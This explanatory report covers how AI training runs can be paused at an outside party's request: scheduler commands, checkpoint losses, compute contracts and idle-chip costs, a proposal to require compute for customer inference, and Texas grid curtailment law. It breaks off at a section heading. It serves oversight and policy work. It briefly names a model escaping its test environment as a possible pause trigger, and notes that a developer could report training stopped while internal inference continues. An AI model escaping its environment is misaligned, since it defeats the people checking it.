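# Pausing AI training at an outside party's request: booked compute, verification and simultaneous stops

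## How a training run is scheduled and what stopping it involves

AI developers produce large models in training runs, which can occupy thousands of chips continuously for weeks or months. Outside parties sometimes want a run to stop temporarily. A government may think the model is dangerous, a grid operator may need the electricity, an evaluator may have found something alarming in a test, or a rival may offer to stop at the same time. In this report, the requester is whoever asks for the stop. A pause is a temporary stop by one developer, and a standstill is a pause by several developers over the same period.

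There are few close precedents for an outsider's request to stop training. Developers imposed several of the 2026 pauses on themselves, and other cases that year concerned models already in service, so they are only indirect evidence. There is better evidence on the mechanics of stopping, because engineers constantly interrupt training for their own reasons, although keeping a run stopped takes more thought. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 deliberate restarts on the company's platform in three months, mostly to change code or test a new configuration. One job on 1,000 GPUs stopped and restarted repeatedly, making 28 separate runs in ten days.

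### From booking to completion

A run starts with a supply of accelerators, chips built for AI work such as data-centre GPUs. Some developers own theirs. Others rent from a compute provider, a company that hires out chips or runs the data centre that holds them, and usually sign a compute reservation months ahead, which books the chips for a fixed future period. The quantities are large. Meta pretrained a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.)

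The engineers then submit the run as a job to a scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which chips and when. The job waits in a queue until enough machines are free. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes what happened next when the developer Upstage pretrained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. The cluster had 504 GPUs in 63 machines. Sixty machines trained the model and three were spares. The scheduler would start either all 60 machines together or none, because a partial start would have left the processes waiting for one another indefinitely. Each machine spent about 25 minutes loading data and saved state. After that, the GPUs worked in lockstep at more than 99% utilisation.

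Utilisation dipped roughly every two and a quarter hours while the cluster saved a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can continue. Each save took between 18 and 32 seconds. A checkpoint has to hold more than the model's weights for a stopped run to continue from where it was. For a run in reinforcement learning (RL) training, a later stage in which a model earns rewards for good results on tasks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators, the step counter and the position in the stored data. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model with its optimiser state takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, according to *All is Not Lost* (2025).

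When a run completes, its chips go to the next job in the queue, and operators leave little idle time between jobs. The 60-machine training sessions on the Solar Open cluster filled about 96.6% of the period Lablup analysed, and the longest ran for more than nine days without a break.

### Why a killed run comes back

Long runs are often interrupted. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days of its Llama 3 run, about one every three hours, and *FFTrainer* (2025) calculates a similar rate for clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, Lablup cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes. Rates for smaller clusters are less certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives four to eight hours between failures for 512 GPUs, while the Solar Open cluster, which is almost the same size, logged 17 failure events in 55 days, about one every three days. The logged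 figure deserves more weight, though it comes from a single cluster.

Operators automate recovery so that they don't have to wake an engineer every three hours. *MoFa* (2025) describes three levels of recovery. At the first, the training software catches a crashed process. At the second, the scheduler catches a broken machine or network link. At the third, the scheduler uses the exit code to catch a job that ended abnormally for unknown reasons. Each level isolates the fault and resumes training from the last checkpoint. According to Wan and colleagues, the system finds replacement machines, rebuilds the software environment on them, loads the checkpoint from storage and repeats any training done since it was saved.

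If someone pauses a run by logging in to a machine and killing the training process, the supervising software handles this like any other abnormal exit. On the Solar Open cluster, the operators had set a retry delay of ten minutes, and a new attempt began a median of 11 minutes after a failed one. Unless someone had also switched off the retries, a killed run would have been loading its last checkpoint again within 15 minutes. Retries can continue even when they keep failing, and one series on that cluster failed 30 times in a row.

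Removing some of the machines is also an unreliable way to stop a run. Some training software responds to a lost machine by redistributing the work among the rest and continuing, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists as the fast recovery option, taking under two minutes. Other jobs need a strict minimum number of machines. Solar Open's job needed 60 of the cluster's 63, so losing any four would have kept it from starting. Something similar happened by accident when nobody renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement. The affected machines could not rejoin the pool, and the retries failed for hours.

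Engineers often submit a long run as a chain of jobs, each waiting on the one before. The manual for *scontrol*, the control command of Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, describes one condition that lets a job start after an earlier job fails and another that lets it start after the earlier job ends for any reason. Under either condition, killing the current job allows the next one to start.

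### The process, the queue, the reservation and the payment

"Stop the run" can therefore mean that the running process stops, that the queue closes so no later job takes its place, that the developer gives up the reservation so the chips go to somebody else, or that payment stops. Each can happen without the others, and schedulers act only on the process and the queue.

In Slurm, the `hold` command keeps a waiting job from starting but, despite its name, does not stop a running one. If an operator applies it to a running job, it takes effect only if the job later returns to the queue, which makes it useful for preventing automatic restarts. `suspend` does stop a running job, by sending its processes a signal to freeze, although some configurations do not support this. A suspended job releases its CPUs, however, and other jobs may start in its place. For maintenance, the Slurm manual therefore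 recommends closing the machines to new jobs before suspending the running ones, and the same order suits a pause. For a single run, `requeuehold` comes closest to what a requester would want, since it takes the job off the machines, puts it back in the queue and holds it there.

Many companies run their training on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across large numbers of machines, and Kueue is an add-on that gives Kubernetes job queues. An administrator can set a stop policy for a whole queue. Under `Hold`, jobs already admitted run to completion and no others start, so a pretraining run with two months left would continue for those two months. Under `HoldAndDrain`, Kueue also removes the admitted jobs from the machines. Kueue's *Troubleshooting delete ClusterQueue* gives a one-line command that stops all the jobs in a queue and bars new ones. The equivalent command for one team's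 queue has an option that lets running jobs continue, so a requester who hears that a queue "has stopped" would do well to ask which variant the operator used.

NVIDIA sells a scheduler called Run:ai. In version 2.20, according to NVIDIA's *Workloads*, stopping a job kills its pods (the containers in which its processes run) and releases the chips, and pressing "Run" starts new pods and resumes the work. According to an older manual page, Run:ai's *runai suspend*, the scheduler will not restart a suspended job until somebody resumes it by hand, and suspension deletes the job's logs and any data outside shared storage. Losing the logs is awkward for a verifier, the party that checks whether a pause is being kept, because they may be the best evidence of what the run was doing when it stopped.

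| Command | The running process | Later jobs | Reservation and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm `hold` | Continues | The held job does not start | No change |
| Slurm `suspend` | Freezes | Others can start on the freed processors | No change |
| Slurm `requeuehold` | Stops and returns to the queue on hold | Others can start | No change |
| Kueue `Hold` | Runs to completion | None start in that queue | No change |
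| Kueue `HoldAndDrain` | Stops | None start in that queue | No change |
| Kueue `stop workload` | Stops and returns to the queue on hold | Others can start | No change |
| NVIDIA Run:ai "Stop" | Stops and releases its chips | Others can start | No change |

The last column varies so little because a scheduler has no connection to the contract under which the developer rents the chips. Slurm also has "reservations" and a command to delete them, but these set machines aside for particular users inside one cluster, so deleting one doesn't change the commercial booking. Whether payment stops depends on the kind of contract. Ori's *Actions*, documentation from a small cloud provider that bills by use, says that suspending a cluster stops all billing. A developer with a take-or-pay contract pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so it keeps paying for idle chips throughout the pause.

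Staff at the developer or its compute provider who have the right permissions can also undo any of these commands in seconds with `release`, `resume` or a click on "Run". A requester who wants more than a promise needs a way to know that nobody has resumed the run.

### How much training a stop loses

A common worry is that an abrupt stop would wreck months of work. It would not, provided that the checkpoints are sound. The run loses only the training since the last checkpoint. If the stop comes at a random moment, that is half the interval between checkpoints on average:

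lost accelerator-hours = number of accelerators × interval in hours ÷ 2

If a run uses 100,000 accelerators and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an unplanned stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 25,000 accelerator-hours. The loss is just under 50,000 accelerator-hours at worst, and almost nothing if the stop comes immediately after a checkpoint. In the Solar Open run, the average loss was fairly close to half the checkpoint interval. The usual interval was 2.23 hours, so the expected loss was 1.1 hours per failure, and Lablup measured an average of 0.98.

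The same cluster uses 25,000 accelerator-hours every 15 minutes, so that amount would be about 0.01% of a 90-day run.

The example is also too pessimistic in assuming checkpoints 30 minutes apart. If 100,000 accelerators suffer a failure every 30 minutes on average, nobody could run them that way, because with failures arriving at random, about 63% of the intervals would end in a crash before the save. The standard rule for choosing the interval, the Young/Daly model, sets it at roughly the square root of 2 × (time per save) × (average time between failures). With a 30-second save and a failure every 30 minutes, that gives about five and a half minutes, and the average loss from an unplanned stop falls to some 4,600 accelerator-hours. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance saved a checkpoint at every training step, which slowed training by less than 0.9%.

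Restarting can use more accelerator time than the lost training did. Reloading took 33 minutes on average on the Solar Open cluster, and a delay that long on 100,000 accelerators would use about 55,000 accelerator-hours. A cluster that failed that often would need a faster reload, so the real figure is presumably lower. Both losses are small compared with the pause itself, which leaves 16.8 million accelerator-hours unused in a week, more than 600 times the lost training in the example.

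A developer can avoid most of the loss with a short notice period, the time between the announcement of a pause and the moment it takes effect. The period must be long enough to finish a checkpoint and copy it somewhere safe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* allows 30 seconds to write a 70-billion-parameter model's checkpoint to a disk inside the training machines, which is then copied to durable storage in the background. *All is Not Lost* calculates that a save of that size can take more than 20 minutes over a slow connection. The durable copy matters if the pause involves cutting the power or handing the machines back. Saving the model therefore requires only minutes of notice, perhaps an hour. A developer that asks for weeks must have other reasons, such as contracts or staff.

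To disrupt training even less, a pause could begin the next time the run fails, since the run has to stop then anyway. Engineers at ByteDance already hold back some code changes until a failure and apply them during the restart. On a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, the wait for a failure would be about three hours.

### Who asks, and with what force

A request to stop a training run takes effect only if someone with permission to enter the commands, or with access to the power supply, acts on it. That person's reason for complying depends on who made the request.

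A government can legally order a developer to stop, punish a refusal, and give the same order to the compute provider. It is the only requester that could in principle control the training process, the queue, the reservation and the payment. However, an order that mentions only training would leave the developer and the provider to dispute what the developer owes.

The compute provider physically controls the machines, which are in its building, and may also run the scheduler. However, it has sold the capacity and must supply it to the customer unless the contract allows a suspension. Responsibility is often divided among several organisations. For the Solar Open cluster, SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA supplied the hardware and VAST Data supplied the storage. Several of them could have stopped the run, and the lapsed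 licences did stop it, though nobody intended that.

A grid operator also has physical control, in its case over electricity, and sometimes has rules or contracts to back it up. Unlike other requesters, it needs fewer megawatts for some hours and has no reason to care what the chips are computing. Moving the run to another region gives the grid operator what it wanted but does nothing for a requester worried about the model. If the developer instead stops training and uses the same chips to answer customers' queries, that requester is satisfied but the load on the grid stays the same.

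Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, normally work at the developer's invitation. Their request to stop is contractually binding if the developer agreed beforehand to stop on certain findings. Otherwise they can only try to persuade the developer, privately or by publishing. Rival developers are in a similar position, but can also offer to stop their own training. The public can only use persuasion, through open letters, protests, and pressure on customers and legislators, until a legislature makes its demand law.

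A suspension agreement can give a requester without legal power some leverage by setting in advance who may call a pause, what stops, who pays and how work resumes. Developers can also bind themselves, as OpenAI has with a rule for pausing suspicious activity, but under such a rule the company still decides whether to pause.

### What a pause may cover

Pretraining is the easiest activity to name in a request because it is one enormous job, or a chain of them, on a large and recognisable share of the cluster. Wan and colleagues describe a typical sequence of stages that starts with a small warm-up run, moves through general text, a richer mixture of data and then longer documents, and sometimes ends with a final tuning stage. A developer under a pause might claim that the stage named in the request has finished and that the next one is a different run, so the request has to settle in advance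 whether later stages count as the same run.

The boundaries of RL training are harder to define, because much of it is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an arrangement in which one group of machines generates the model's answers, another scores them, and a third updates the weights. If only the third group stops, the model no longer changes, but the other two could keep producing scored answers for use after the pause. A requester who wants no progress towards the next model would have to ask for all three groups to stop. A requester who worries about what the model does while it practises its tasks should care most about the group that generates the answers.

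Researchers also run small experiments to try out ideas before committing a large cluster to them. Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 language-model training jobs at ByteDance in three months, most of which cannot have been frontier runs. A pause on all training would stop all such jobs. The usual remedy is to pause only runs above a certain size, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used). That would let small jobs continue, including the research that makes the next large run more efficient.

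Internal inference, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, is the activity most likely to continue during a pause on training. Schedulers treat it as a separate kind of work. NVIDIA's Run:ai, for example, lists training and inference as different job types, and its older suspend command did not work on inference. An operator could stop every training job on such a cluster and truthfully report that training had ceased, while a finished model kept writing code for its successor on nearby machines.

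## Booked compute during a pause: contracts, costs and other uses for the chips

An engineer can stop a training run in seconds, but the developer has often committed to paying for the chips for months or years. Who bears the cost of a pause depends mostly on the booking terms. Some customers can cancel for free if they do so early enough, while others have paid in full before their first job starts.

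### Short bookings from AWS and Google Cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out GPUs for fixed future periods, which it calls Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can book a block up to eight weeks before it starts. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* lists lengths of one to 14 days, or any multiple of seven days up to 182. AWS charges the full price up front and bills it within 12 hours of the purchase, and the customer cannot cancel. On the last day, AWS starts shutting down the machines at 11:00 UTC, whether or not the customer has used them.

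Suppose a developer has paid for a 28-day block and a two-week pause begins on the eighth day. Work resumes on day 22 with a week left, so the developer gets 14 days of training for the price of 28. AWS lets customers add days to the end of a block, but that doesn't recover the money spent on the idle days.

Google Cloud's equivalent is a reservation in "calendar mode", which lasts between one and 90 days. Google charges for it from the start time to the end time and takes nothing in advance. According to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, the customer can cancel without charge if the start is more than 30 days away. The customer can also cancel within 24 hours of Google's approval if the start is at least four days away. Otherwise the customer cannot cancel or change the reservation. When it ends, Google deletes it and stops or deletes the machines using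 it, so a paused run needs its checkpoint stored somewhere else by then.

The 30-day rule gives a developer a reason to ask for a long notice period, even though saving the model takes only minutes. If the requester announces a pause 31 days before it takes effect, the developer can cancel every Google reservation due to start during the pause. If a six-week pause starts without notice, the developer can cancel only the reservations due to start in roughly the last 12 days. Reservations that have already started cost the same in both cases.

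AWS also offers future-dated capacity reservations, which customers can book up to 120 days ahead and, since June 2026, cancel. Cancelling may incur a charge, depending on the timing, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026) explains that the customer sees a quote before confirming. A similar quote would help in a pause, since the parties would at least know the amount in dispute.

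Capacity Blocks are small compared with the largest training runs. An organisation can reserve at most 256 machines through them for any one date. AWS equates 64 machines with 512 GPUs, so the limit is 2,048 GPUs, an eighth of the number Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. Developers that need more negotiate their own contracts.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Those contracts are normally private, but Anthropic had to describe several of them in October 2026 when it published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before offering shares. Its agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon set minimum amounts that it owes "regardless of actual usage", according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimums in an amended filing are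 $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic pays as the providers deliver the capacity. It can end any of the three agreements only if the provider seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered.

These three agreements are less than a third of the total. By 10 November Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts worth $630 billion and puts the non-cancellable share at 70% by value. National Law Review's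 *Anthropic’s S-1* reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without a fixed commitment.

A short pause need not cause a shortfall under a spending minimum that runs for a decade. Anthropic's minimum with Amazon runs to April 2036, and Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Spread evenly over about ten years, $110 billion comes to roughly $1.3 billion every six weeks. If Amazon bills by use, Anthropic could stop using the chips for six weeks, use more of them later and owe no shortfall. If Amazon bills for reserved chips even when they are idle, the idle weeks cost money but presumably count towards the minimum. The pause doesn't increase the minimum in either case. A pause would be a bigger problem if it lasted too long for Anthropic to catch up, or if the contract also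 set yearly minimums.

Anthropic can leave its agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, more easily. The agreements cover up to $120.5 billion of capacity, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes similar terms for the original May 2026 deal, at $1.25 billion a month.

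Even so, cancelling would be a poor response to a short pause. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion over the 90 days of notice and then have no chips. Sitting out a six-week pause would cost about $4.3 billion, and Anthropic would keep the chips. SpaceXAI, which trains its own Grok models, can also cancel. A rival developer can usually only ask for a pause, but SpaceXAI could also give notice that it is taking back its chips.

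| Booking | When the customer pays | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Block | In full, at purchase | None |
| Google calendar reservation | From start time to end time | Free cancellation more than 30 days before the start, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least four days away |
| Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft | As the provider delivers capacity, with a minimum for the whole term | A serious breach that the supplier fails to remedy; for Microsoft, also capacity it never delivered |
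| Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI | Monthly | 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in early 2027 |

Some of the same suppliers finance Anthropic. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, which it releases in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A pause that stopped only training might not affect this money. If the pause also delayed the delivery of new chips, Anthropic could lose some of the financing while still owing its minimum payments.

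### Whether an order or a request excuses payment

A developer paying for idle chips could look for relief in three kinds of contract clause. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. A change-of-law clause shifts costs, or lets the parties renegotiate, when new legislation makes the contract illegal or much more expensive to perform. A suspension clause lets the provider cut off service in stated circumstances, for example if the customer is breaking the law, and charges may or may not continue during the suspension.

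A developer that pauses by its own choice is unlikely to be excused under any of them, because nothing has prevented it from performing and no law has changed. A request without legal force probably leaves it in the same position. The developer could have refused, so a provider would treat an evaluator's request much like a fall in demand, and Zinner notes that using less capacity does not by itself release Anthropic from its minimums. This is a real obstacle to voluntary pauses, because a developer that cooperates pays for idle chips it could have fully used by refusing.

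A legal order strengthens the developer's argument, though perhaps not by much. The developer's main promise is to pay, and an order to stop training does not prevent payment. The developer can also still run inference on the chips. Zinner mentions "certain adjustments and exceptions" to the shortfall payments that Anthropic would owe Google and Amazon, and one of these might conceivably cover a government order. But a ban on training is not a breach by the supplier, so it would not let Anthropic end the agreements.

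The answer could be different if the government sent the order to the compute provider. Anthropic pays as its providers deliver capacity, so a provider that had to switch off the machines could not bill for them. The provider, rather than Anthropic, would then need a force majeure clause to show that it had not broken its promise to deliver. Two orders with the same effect on training could therefore leave different companies with the loss, so a government should choose deliberately which company to order, or say in the order who pays.

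### The cost of idle chips

The calculation itself is simple:

cost of idle chips = number of accelerators × hours idle × price per accelerator-hour

The price is harder to estimate. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that the hourly rate for one type of machine, the p5e, rose from $43.26 to $49.75 in Northern California. Each machine has eight GPUs, so the new rate is about $6.22 per GPU-hour. A customer that takes 100,000 accelerators for several years should pay far less than the published price for a short booking of a few hundred, so the table also shows an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour.

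| Time idle | 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour | At $6.22 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $4.8 million | $14.9 million |
| 11 days | $52.8 million | $164 million |
| Six weeks | $202 million | $627 million |
| 90 days | $432 million | $1.34 billion |

At the lower price, the 25,000 accelerator-hours of training that an abrupt stop might destroy would add only $50,000.

Suppose the developer booked the 100,000 accelerators for a 90-day run and the six-week pause falls in the middle. It pays $202 million for idle chips. To finish the run, it must then buy six more weeks, if they are available, for another $202 million. The pause raises the cost of the run from $432 million to about $634 million.

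Anthropic's filing allows a rough estimate of what a pause would cost a whole company. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about $194 million a day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that share still holds, a six-week pause that idled all the chips used for this work would cost around $5.4 billion. Anthropic could afford this, since it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Tully's account. A smaller developer with similar contracts and less cash might not survive it.

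The bill for the chips also excludes whatever the delayed model would have earned. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and at that rate of growth a six-week delay could easily cost more in lost sales than in rent. The lost sales are much harder to estimate, because some customers would keep using the older model.

### A suspension agreement, and the stop-work clause as a model

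AWS and Google treat a customer that has paused training like any other customer, so the parties have to make their own arrangements. A suspension agreement needs to settle what triggers a pause, what it covers, who pays, whether the booking is extended, who gets priority when work resumes and when the pause expires. A US federal purchasing clause, eCFR's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, deals with most of these points. Its current wording dates from August 1989.

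Under this clause the contracting officer, the official in charge of a government contract, can order the contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for 90 days. The contractor must comply immediately and take reasonable steps to limit its costs. Within the 90 days, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work. If the officer cancels the order or lets it expire, the contractor must resume work. The government then adjusts the price, the delivery schedule or both if the stoppage made the work slower or more expensive. The contractor normally has 30 days after the stoppage ends to claim an adjustment, though the officer can accept a later claim if the facts justify it.

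The *trigger* in the federal clause is a written order that the contracting officer must identify as a stop-work order. This prevents disputes about whether an email was an instruction or an opinion. A suspension agreement should likewise name the people who can call a pause and the form they must use. The contracting officer can stop work "at any time" and needs no particular reason, but a developer is unlikely to give an evaluator or a rival that much power. It would probably insist on a list of findings that justify a pause, such as a model escaping from its test environment.

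The officer can limit the *scope* of a stop to one part of a contract. A suspension agreement has to specify which run and stages it covers and what the chips may be used for in the meantime. If the provider rents them to another developer, the first developer loses less money, but the second may use them to train its own model. That won't bother a requester worried about one particular model, but one that wants the whole field to slow down will have achieved very little.

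On *payment*, the clause requires the contractor to limit its loss and lets it recover the rest. A developer could accept the same terms, putting its idle chips to a permitted use and claiming only the rent that this use didn't cover. If the chips in the six-week example earned half their rent from other work, the claim would fall from $202 million to $101 million. In a federal contract, the party that called the stop pays, which also discourages it from calling one lightly. A government could pay for a training pause in the same way, but most evaluators couldn't afford even one day of a large cluster. When an evaluator calls the stop, the realistic choices are for the developer to bear the loss up to an agreed limit or for several developers to pay into a fund beforehand.

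Under the federal rules, even if the government terminates the work because the contractor defaulted, it must still allow the reasonable costs that resulted from the stop-work order. The same principle would be useful for AI. A developer has a strong reason to fight an evaluator's finding if it recovers its idle-chip costs only when the evaluator turns out to be wrong, and less reason if it recovers them either way.

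*Extension of the booking* corresponds to the change in the delivery schedule, but the comparison is less exact here. The contracting officer controls the schedule, while a developer's booking usually depends on a compute provider that may already have sold the following weeks. The provider therefore has to sign the suspension agreement too, or put matching terms in its own contract. If it cannot extend the booking, it could offer *priority on return*, the first claim on the next free block of similar size. Without this, developers that stop together could restart weeks apart.

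*Expiry* is the most difficult term. A federal stop-work order lasts longer than 90 days only if the contractor agrees, according to subpart 42.13 of the federal purchasing rules, *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*. Cancelling an order requires the same approvals as issuing it, so a more junior official cannot quietly lift it under pressure. Both rules would suit a training pause. The automatic return to work when an order expires is more worrying, because a dangerous model is no safer after 90 days, and a developer that expects the pause to lapse can wait it out. But few developers would sign an agreement with no time limit, and no provider could plan around one. The federal rules require the officer to decide before the deadline whether to let the work continue or end it for good and settle the costs. An agreement on training could similarly treat the run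 as terminated if the problem remains unsolved at the deadline.

The government is also the customer, so it can compensate the contractor by raising a price it was going to pay anyway. An outsider who asks for a training pause has no such price to adjust and would have to find the money elsewhere.

### Giving the chips to customers

Developers can reduce the cost of booked compute during a pause by using the chips for other work. Google lists short-term increases in inference among the uses for its calendar reservations. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic stopped training, it could presumably switch at least some of the chips to serving paying customers quickly.

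In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, proposed a plan for regulation called *How to pace the US frontier*. The first of its four options is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. The US government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers and to leave any chips without customers idle.

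The group likes this rule mainly because it is simple. It thinks the government could require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, and an auditor who enforces the 100% rule does not have to decide whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Companies keep earning money, and the rule also covers internal inference, which a ban on training alone would miss. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume, and suggests skipping the pause if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

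One objection is that Chinese developers would catch up. The group estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to close the gap if US companies stopped. It argues that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and that a pause would cut off the supply of better models to copy. This is plausible, but the one-year estimate is a judgement. If Chinese developers depend less on American work than the group believes, the time available is closer to four months than to twelve.

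To check compliance, the group wants auditors from the government or an independent organisation to work inside the companies with the same access as a privileged employee. They would confirm that the inference is for outsiders and that nobody is saving the results for training. The group thinks interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough. It considers embedded auditors good enough for a domestic rule and would use technical checks on the chips mainly for an international one.

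The group admits that the pause would have loopholes. Companies could generate large amounts of data early and store it for later training. Their engineers could also keep making inference more efficient, which would help later RL training. A company that halved the cost of producing answers during the pause could afterwards generate twice as many in training for the same money. A developer might also sell inference to a friendly company, have it generate and grade training data, and buy the data back. To limit this, the group proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data they keep from serving customers, including the customers' own data. These loopholes would let a company prepare for its next large training run but not carry it out during the pause.

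Read literally, a strict 100% rule would also forbid testing a model for dangerous behaviour, because that takes compute and is not inference for an outside customer. Yet those tests might show when it was safe to resume. The group says that it would like to allow safety research during the pause if possible, but it expects that such research will be hard to tell apart from work on capabilities.

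It is also doubtful that customers could use all the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. To use all of its compute for customers, Anthropic would have to serve almost four times as much. It has unmet demand, but nobody outside the company knows how much. If every large developer offered several times as much inference in the same week, prices would presumably fall sharply. The group proposes no compensation for chips that remain idle.

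In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion would have covered its entire bill for compute and infrastructure, about $9 billion, even if most of its chips had been idle. Its newer contracts are much larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, while Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can also reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If a long pause left them with an ageing model while foreign developers released better ones, Anthropic could lose the income it needed to pay for the pause.

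The AI Futures Project's second option is milder and could last longer. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves up to 5% for improving their models. They would have to publish all the code and results from the safety research, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. They could also donate the safety compute to independent safety organisations.

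Publication is meant to spare the auditors from judging what the research is for, because a company that used the safety portion to improve its models would pay for all the compute and then share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods in their experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety work less relevant. They could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, case by case. The group suggests starting the safety portion at about 5%, which is small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raising it to 25% once the arrangement works.

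This would be a drastic change for a company like Anthropic, where training, research and internal use took at least 66% of compute spending. Cutting that share to 5% would reduce it by more than nine-tenths. In its modelling, the group assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective figure is 10%.

But even 5% of a very large fleet can support a serious training run. A company with a million accelerators would have 50,000 left for improving its models, about three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The 70% and 25% minimums also wouldn't guarantee that a particular run stops when a requester wants it to, because the company could continue it more slowly on the remaining chips.

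The group's members disagree about when to begin. They are confident that aggressive limits would be right once AI can do essentially all of a company's software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some would clearly favour such limits now, while others expect starting now to be neutral or only slightly good. All support an immediate trial of moderate limits, and the trial they recommend most is a minimum of 5% to 20% for published safety research.

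## When the Texas grid operator cuts data centre power

The AI Futures Project's rules are a proposal, but Texas already has a law that lets an outside party, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), make a data centre cut its computing. ERCOT runs the grid for most of the state and orders cuts when electricity is short, whatever the chips are computing.

Governor Greg Abbott signed the law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. Utility Dive reported at the time that it combines compulsory power cuts with a voluntary programme for large customers.

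### What Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT do

The main rules in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* apply to customers who want a new or larger grid connection that would take the load at one site above 75 megawatts. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), which regulates the state's utilities and writes the detailed rules, can lower that threshold but not raise it.

These customers must tell their utility about on-site backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand. When the grid is in or close to an emergency, ERCOT may warn customers with such generators that an order could follow. It can give the order once it has used every available market service except those that stabilise the grid's frequency. ERCOT sends the order to the utility, which must then require the customer to run its generators or cut its load. The Act requires "reasonable notice" but does not specify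 how many hours.

If the shortage gets worse, ERCOT can resort to firm load shed, in which utilities disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. Utilities must have a procedure for disconnecting each new customer on the high-voltage transmission network, and any equipment this needs must be in place before the customer connects. The Act does not specify the equipment. The requirement to have a procedure has no 75-megawatt minimum, but it covers only sites connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial and gas facilities. Utilities must consult the customer only as far as is feasible.

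ERCOT must also run a service that pays large customers to cut their power use, chosen through competitive bids. Customers that already reduce their use when wholesale prices rise cannot take part, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for cuts they would have made anyway.

| Kind of cut | Customers | When | Notice | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with enough backup generation | After ERCOT has used the available market services | "Reasonable" | Run generators or cut load |
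| Firm load shed | Non-critical transmission customers connected after 2025 | As a last resort | No minimum | Accept the cut |
| Paid service | Customers of at least 75 MW that win a contract | When ERCOT expects an emergency | At least 24 hours | Stay down until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely recall the load |

The Act itself sets no penalty for a customer that ignores an order. The law firm McGuireWoods noted in July 2025 that the PUC had considerable discretion over enforcement. Fines matter less here than in most regulation, because the utility can refuse to connect a site that lacks the equipment and can disconnect one that is already running.

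### The rules in late 2026

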